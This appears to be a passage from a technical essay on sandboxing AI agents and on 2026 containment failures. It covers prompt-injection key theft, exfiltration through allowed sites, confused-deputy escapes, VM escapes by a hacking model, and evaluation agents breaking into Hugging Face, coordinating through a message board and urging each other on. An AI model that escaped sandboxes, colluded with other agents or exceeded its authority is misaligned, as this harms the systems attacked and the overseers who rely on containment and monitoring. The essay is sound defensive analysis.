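A microVM isn't necessarily lighter than a container. The few megabytes cover only the monitor, and the kernel and programs inside the microVM need additional memory. Cloudflare's estimate of hundreds of megabytes for a typical container presumably includes the programs. Amazon also timed the boot of a bare system, without a compiler and a large project loaded. But speed is no longer much of an argument against virtual machines. Starting a new one for each of the 40 short programs in the earlier example would add 5 seconds at 125 milliseconds each, compared with 20 seconds for containers at 500 milliseconds each.

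Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three of these arrangements, each used in a different product. On the chat website, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on a server. Claude Code's sandbox runs on the programmer's machine. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a full virtual machine on the user's computer, because its users can't be expected to judge shell commands.

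At first, the whole Cowork agent ran inside the virtual machine. No program outside it was set up to grant exceptions, so neither a persuasive prompt injection nor a tired user could get one granted. But Cowork was useless whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and left only the code that the agent executes inside. Anthropic thinks this reduced security only slightly, since the virtual machine still limits that code's access to files and the network.

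### A script that steals a key

Suppose Ana asks her agent to get an old project working. An attacker has altered the project's instructions to tell AI agents to run a setup script. The script reads Ana's private SSH key, a file in her home folder that lets her log in to her company's servers, and sends it to the attacker's server. The model is fooled and tries to run the script.

In this example, file limits block the script from everything in Ana's home folder except the project, and network limits let it connect only to a site that distributes software packages.

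| Limits in force | What happens |
|---|---|
| Approval prompts only | Ana is shown a command that runs a setup script. If she approves it, the attacker gets the key. |
| File limits only | The kernel refuses to open the key. The script can still send the attacker everything in the project. |
| Network limits only | The script reads the key but can't send it. It can alter a shell start-up file, so that the key goes out when Ana next opens a terminal. |
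| Both | The script can't read the key or contact the attacker's server. |
| Both, but with an allowed site where anyone can post | The key is safe. The script can post the project's files to the attacker's account on that site. |

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed a colleague a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions and persuaded the colleague to paste it into Claude Code. One step told Claude to read the user's cloud access keys and send them to an outside server, which it did in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, Claude's training to distrust text from strangers didn't help. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped the attack.

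Anthropic insists on restricting file access as well as network access because a process that can write files anywhere can usually get around network limits. It can arrange for another process, one without those limits, to make the connection.

The last two cases are worse on default settings. Claude Code and Cursor both let sandboxed commands read the folder that holds SSH keys by default, so only the network limit protects the keys. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* confirms that the folder is always readable under the default read setting. If the allowed sites include one where anyone can post, the attacker can still get the key. Cursor's default list includes github.com, where anyone can open an account and upload files. On paper, then, a Cursor user on default settings may have the key stolen even with two limits in force.

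Users can close this gap. In October 2026, Cursor added a setting that hides most of the disk from sandboxed commands, including everything in the SSH folder except the list of known servers. Claude Code can block access to named files or to all of the user's files outside its working folders. For its own staff, OpenAI (2026) blocks pastebin.com, a site for posting text publicly, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

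### Credentials the agent is meant to use

Hiding a key from an agent works only if the agent doesn't need it. An agent that publishes Ana's code, for example, has to log in to GitHub. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* states that an agent's code can use any files, credentials and network access in its environment.

Claude Code can mask a credential by giving the command a meaningless placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value when the command sends a request to a permitted site. As with Cloudflare's isolates, the untrusted code never holds the real credential. But its requests still carry Ana's authority, so an injected command could use the token for anything GitHub lets Ana do with it. This makes the proxy a confused deputy, even if the permitted hosts are chosen carefully.

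The cloud version of Claude Code goes further by keeping the real Git token outside the sandbox, which holds only a limited credential for a separate Git proxy. The proxy checks each operation, for example to make sure the agent sends code only to its assigned branch, and then attaches the real token. Only software that understands Git can make this check, so the proxy becomes part of the trusted computing base.

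### Leaks through permitted sites

Claude Code's proxy normally allows or blocks connections based on the server name that the sandboxed program supplies, without decrypting the traffic. Anthropic warns that a program might therefore name an allowed site while the encrypted request inside is for another, a technique called domain fronting. A company can install its own proxy to decrypt and inspect traffic, but it then has to trust that proxy with everything the agent sends.

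Decrypting traffic doesn't always prevent leaks, because data can leave through an approved site. An outside researcher showed Anthropic how this could happen in Cowork, which has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was an approved address.

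Anthropic had treated its allowlist as a list of destinations. It now describes each entry as granting access to every function the site offers, including uploading files to strangers' accounts. To fix the problem, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts requests to Anthropic only if they carry the session's own token. Anthropic's servers couldn't have made this check, because they can't distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's request.

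The virtual machine had worked correctly throughout. Anthropic observes that in all its products, the failures were in the parts it had written itself, not in the standard components. This gives some support for keeping the trusted computing base small and old, but a widely used component can't express a rule about whose account a file goes to, so somebody has to write that part.

### Permitted files and the lists that protect them

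An agent needs to change the project's files, so a prompt-injected agent could add harmful lines to a program that Ana later runs outside any sandbox. Version control helps if she reads the changes before running the program. Cowork can also let an agent read and write files in a folder without permission to delete them, which would have protected Ana's three weeks of work from deletion but not from bad edits.

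The sandboxes protect the files most likely to cause trouble if changed. NVIDIA's security testers consider it mandatory to block changes to configuration files wherever they are, since agents and editors often run the commands these files specify outside any sandbox. Listing all of these files is difficult. Cursor protects Claude Code's settings as well as its own, because one agent might otherwise plant a command for another to run. Codex makes Git's whole folder read-only, a blunter rule that doesn't require listing the individual files inside it.

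These lists have the same weakness as Java's list of restricted packages. They are shorter, and most of the disk is already write-protected, so a missing entry exposes less. But they can go out of date within a single session. For example, Anthropic's separate program for sandboxing an entire process identifies most of the files to protect when it starts on Linux, so it doesn't protect copies of them in projects that the agent downloads later.

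### Programs outside the sandbox

Much of Claude Code runs outside its command sandbox. The tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages run in the main process and follow permission rules instead. Helper programs, such as the local servers that supply agents with extra tools, run with the user's full permissions. So do hooks, which are commands that users or projects set to run automatically at certain points.

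This can undo a limit that looks secure. If Ana blocks sandboxed commands from reading her SSH key, the block doesn't apply to the agent's own file-reading tool, which needs a separate rule. The sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't restrict the tool that fetches web pages. When a sandboxed script prints something it has read, the text goes back to the model, so it reaches the company that runs the model and becomes available to every other tool the agent has.

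A sandboxed command can also get other programs on the machine to act for it. Docker, for example, runs a background service with broad control over the computer, and programs send it requests through a special file called a socket. Anthropic warns that letting a command use that socket effectively gives it access to the whole host system. The kernel still enforces every limit on the command, but the Docker service carries out the request and is not under those limits.

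For these reasons, the command sandbox isn't enough for unattended work, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*. Anthropic instead recommends isolating all of Claude Code, including the file tools, helpers and hooks. An agent that controls the screen is harder to isolate. In Claude Code, screen control uses the person's real desktop, with a prompt for each application.

Stronger isolation also hides the agent from the people who are supposed to watch it. Companies often install security software that looks for suspicious activity on employees' computers, but that software can't inspect what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appears to it as a single process. Anthropic's remedy so far is to let administrators collect logs from Cowork afterward, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

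## 2026: agent containment failures and the responses

Cowork's virtual machine worked as designed while files leaked through an approved site. Some 2026 incidents followed the same pattern, but in others the isolation itself failed.

- In July, agents left a sealed environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems, after exploiting unknown flaws in a package service that the sandbox let them use, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).
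- On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had attacked three real organisations from a partner's test environment, which had internet access because of a misconfiguration.
- Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, published Pillar Security's findings of July, seven ways past the sandboxes of four coding agents, mostly through trusted programs outside the sandbox that acted on files the agent had written.
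- In August, Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, described a test at the security company Trail of Bits in which a model escaped from a virtual machine through flaws in the software that isolated it.
- In October, Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation, that could let an approved server pass data on to an unapproved one.

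Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic ran their evaluations without the safeguards that protect their public products, to measure the most the models could do. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often a customer's agent will misbehave, but a fairer test of the isolation, which was supposed to contain the models even without those safeguards.

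### Five kinds of cause

| Cause | Where it occurred | Nearest parallel in Java |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the boundary itself | Trail of Bits' virtual machine, OpenAI's containers, two of Pillar's cases | Type confusion, gaps in the list of restricted packages |
| A service let through the boundary | OpenAI's package service, Vercel's approved servers, one of Pillar's cases | Confused deputies |
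| A trusted program on the far side | Four of Pillar's cases | Confused deputies |
| Misconfiguration | Anthropic's evaluations | A program running without a Security Manager |
| Alerts that stopped nothing | OpenAI in May and June | Flaws reported in April 2012 and exploited that August |

Some incidents belong in several rows. OpenAI's technical report describes two agents that, on 9 July, separately gained full control of the virtual machine hosting their sandbox. When the second agent tried to reach the internet from there, the next boundary, a set of network controls outside the machine, blocked the connection. The agent then got out through the package service, which those controls allowed it to use.

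Two of Pillar's cases came from incomplete lists. Antigravity, Google's coding editor, had a macOS sandbox profile that allowed whatever it didn't forbid, the opposite of Chrome's. Codex trusted a command by name, without accounting for everything its options could do.

### Deputies outside the sandbox

OpenAI had removed the agents' direct internet connection, but they could still use its package service, which had internet access so that it could fetch software. The agents got the service to send requests for them. The service was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, and it closely resembled the Java library methods that loaded forbidden classes for applets.

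The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. Sandboxing controls only the first. Vercel's filter had the same gap because it checked which server the agent contacted but could not control what that server contacted next. The researchers who found the flaw had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

In four of Pillar's cases, the deputy was a program on the user's own computer. For example, a sandboxed agent that is allowed to write to Ana's project folder can put a settings file there. Her editor later treats the file as hers and runs the commands it specifies with all of her permissions. The agent has broken no rule, and the kernel allows the commands because they come from Ana's editor.

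Fournet and Gordon found much the same gap in stack inspection, except that here the agent may have exited hours before the editor opens the file. Cohen and colleagues recommend recording which files an agent wrote, a simple form of the labels in CaMeL and FIDES. Their company sells a product that does this, but the advice follows from the cases.

The vendors have fixed the five cases that affected Codex, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI. Google lowered the severity rating of the two in Antigravity because it considered them difficult to exploit.

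The package service also connected sandboxes that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. Many of the sandboxes used the same credentials for the service, and agents left notes there for one another, at first to ask for missing files and later to share passwords and divide up work. Each sandbox separated its agent from the host, but nothing adequately separated the agents from each other. Chrome's designers had faced a similar problem when websites shared a renderer.

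Those notes could change what another agent did. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's servers, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. The second agent had no authority to permit this, so the model had become a confused deputy too. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part, which is some evidence that training helped, though not reliably.

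### Misconfiguration and missed alerts

In Anthropic's incidents, Claude was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner had left the connection open. Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of anything, so a stronger virtual machine would have made no difference.

The first review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real systems, about one in 23,500. The review had missed some transcripts, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The rate per run is low, but laboratories run such tests many thousands of times.

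Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude repeatedly described the real systems as part of the simulation in its written reasoning. Researchers then replayed parts of the worst transcript, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, but maintains that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

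OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the responders correctly traced the activity to a hacking evaluation that was using the package service as a message board and a route to other machines, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After the agents' traffic crashed the service on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

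Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. In a commentary on both companies' reports, Alderson calls OpenAI's timeline damning. The account of the earlier warnings comes mostly from OpenAI. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, but they concentrated on 7 to 13 July (METR, 2026).

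The tests gave agents a reason to look for a way out. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and some of those may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

### Does a virtual machine still suffice?

Dinaburg asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from the kind of virtual machine he normally used as a sandbox. The virtual machine ran under QEMU on a Linux host. After each escape, he updated the host's software and let the model try again.

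| Attempt | State of the host | Flaws the model used |
|---|---|---|
| First | As Dinaburg normally ran it | A kernel flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier |
| Second | Latest kernel for his version of Debian Linux | Two publicly known bugs in a networking library |
| Third | Newest QEMU and networking library, built with few features | Three unknown flaws and a kernel bug whose fix hadn't reached Debian |

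Schneier (2026) introduced the result in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* with the words "It won't work". He concluded that people can no longer assume "a mere VM" will contain a sufficiently advanced agent.

The evidence is strong but has some weaknesses. The first attempt froze the host instead of completing the escape, though Dinaburg had no doubt the model would have succeeded with more work. He started the agent outside the virtual machine, which made cheating possible, and relied on being able to inspect the final exploit. He had also switched off the host's protections against processor flaws. The model tried to take advantage of that but found the method too unreliable, so the setting probably doesn't explain the result.

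Others put more of the blame on maintenance. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) took the test as proof that virtual machines and operating systems need better maintenance. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, argued that the Hugging Face breach was more about containment than about the attacker, and that long-established security basics still decide the outcome. Whiteley (2026), in *The AI escape is a red herring*, blamed people's inability to tell a good sandbox from a bad one.

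Dinaburg's own results partly support them. Faster patching could have prevented the first two escapes and might have interrupted the third, since one of the four flaws already had a fix. But the model could have looked for a replacement, as attackers on Java did when they swapped one flaw for another. A host's owner also can't install a fix for a flaw that nobody else has found.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) mostly assesses other people's arguments. He faults OpenAI for doing nothing about the message board in May and for rebuilding the package service in July without patching a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. The agents later used a known kernel flaw to leave a container and reach OpenAI's internal systems, which supports the critics who blame poor maintenance.

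Green also worries about what agents in separate sandboxes can do to each other. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he points out that the agents' notes changed what their readers did. He argues that if email or shared documents replaced the package service, personal agents would have the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another. A better virtual machine around each agent wouldn't prevent that, because the instructions would travel through services the agents are supposed to use.

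Dinaburg is right about the case he tested, in which a model skilled at hacking was told to escape an ordinary virtual machine. But the virtual machine's strength matters for only one of the five causes, and the year's worst damage depended on the others. OpenAI's agents needed the package service to reach Hugging Face, while Anthropic's models had an open connection.

Most users don't order their agents to escape, so the risk also depends on how often agents try to escape unprompted. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful outside them. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced this by up to 96%. A reduction of 96% would still leave a rate of about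 1.3% for a model that had reached outside in a third of cases. The scenarios were designed to tempt the models, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI removed the package service from its research sandboxes, paused some training, and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines. Two independent sets of network controls restrict that code, one at the sandbox and one at the wider group of computers, so a single failure shouldn't open a route to the internet.

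For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, responders understood what the agents were doing and let them continue. The new rule would have required a pause if the alert had counted as severe enough.

OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. It says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it tested this in hindsight, after improving the monitor using what it learned from the incident. Anthropic found that its own new monitors of this type would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Its separate system for blocking actions as they happen did catch the behaviour.

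Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic moved high-risk evaluations to stronger isolation and set rules for outside partners. Before an evaluation begins, partners should have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that each task has a solution. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet rather than say that it has no access, which may be false.

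These changes haven't ended the problem. Green reports that OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model in September after catching an agent communicating with an outside chatbot.

### Smaller interfaces, separate hardware and proofs

A virtual machine needs simulated devices, such as a disk, a network card and perhaps a display, and the code behind each one may contain a flaw. Dinaburg's third attempt suggests that removing features from a general-purpose virtual machine monitor isn't always enough. Firecracker, which was built to simulate very few devices, did better, because the model froze the host but didn't escape. One test by one model can't establish that Firecracker is safe, and it still depends on the host's kernel, so its users need to patch that promptly too.

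Patching can be slow even when the vendor knows about a flaw. In mid-October, the researchers said Vercel had told them it needed time to fix its flaw because the solution wasn't yet clear.

Separate hardware would remove the shared host. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes Guillotine, a virtual machine monitor proposed by James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali to contain powerful models. It would enforce isolation in hardware, have no outside network connection and include fail-safes modelled on those of nuclear power plants. This design would suit dangerous tests better than everyday work, because an agent that installs packages or answers Ana's mail needs a connection, and any service at the other end could become a deputy again.

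A machine-checked proof can rule out whole classes of flaws in the boundary. The seL4 kernel has such a proof, but verifying even that small kernel took 20 person-years. AI may reduce the effort required, but a proof's value still depends on which property it establishes. A proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error, for example, guarantees far less than a proof that a virtual machine monitor isolates the code inside it.

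A proof also covers only the rules its authors wrote down. A verified kernel could have kept OpenAI's agents in their containers, but it would still have delivered their requests to the package service, because OpenAI had allowed those requests.
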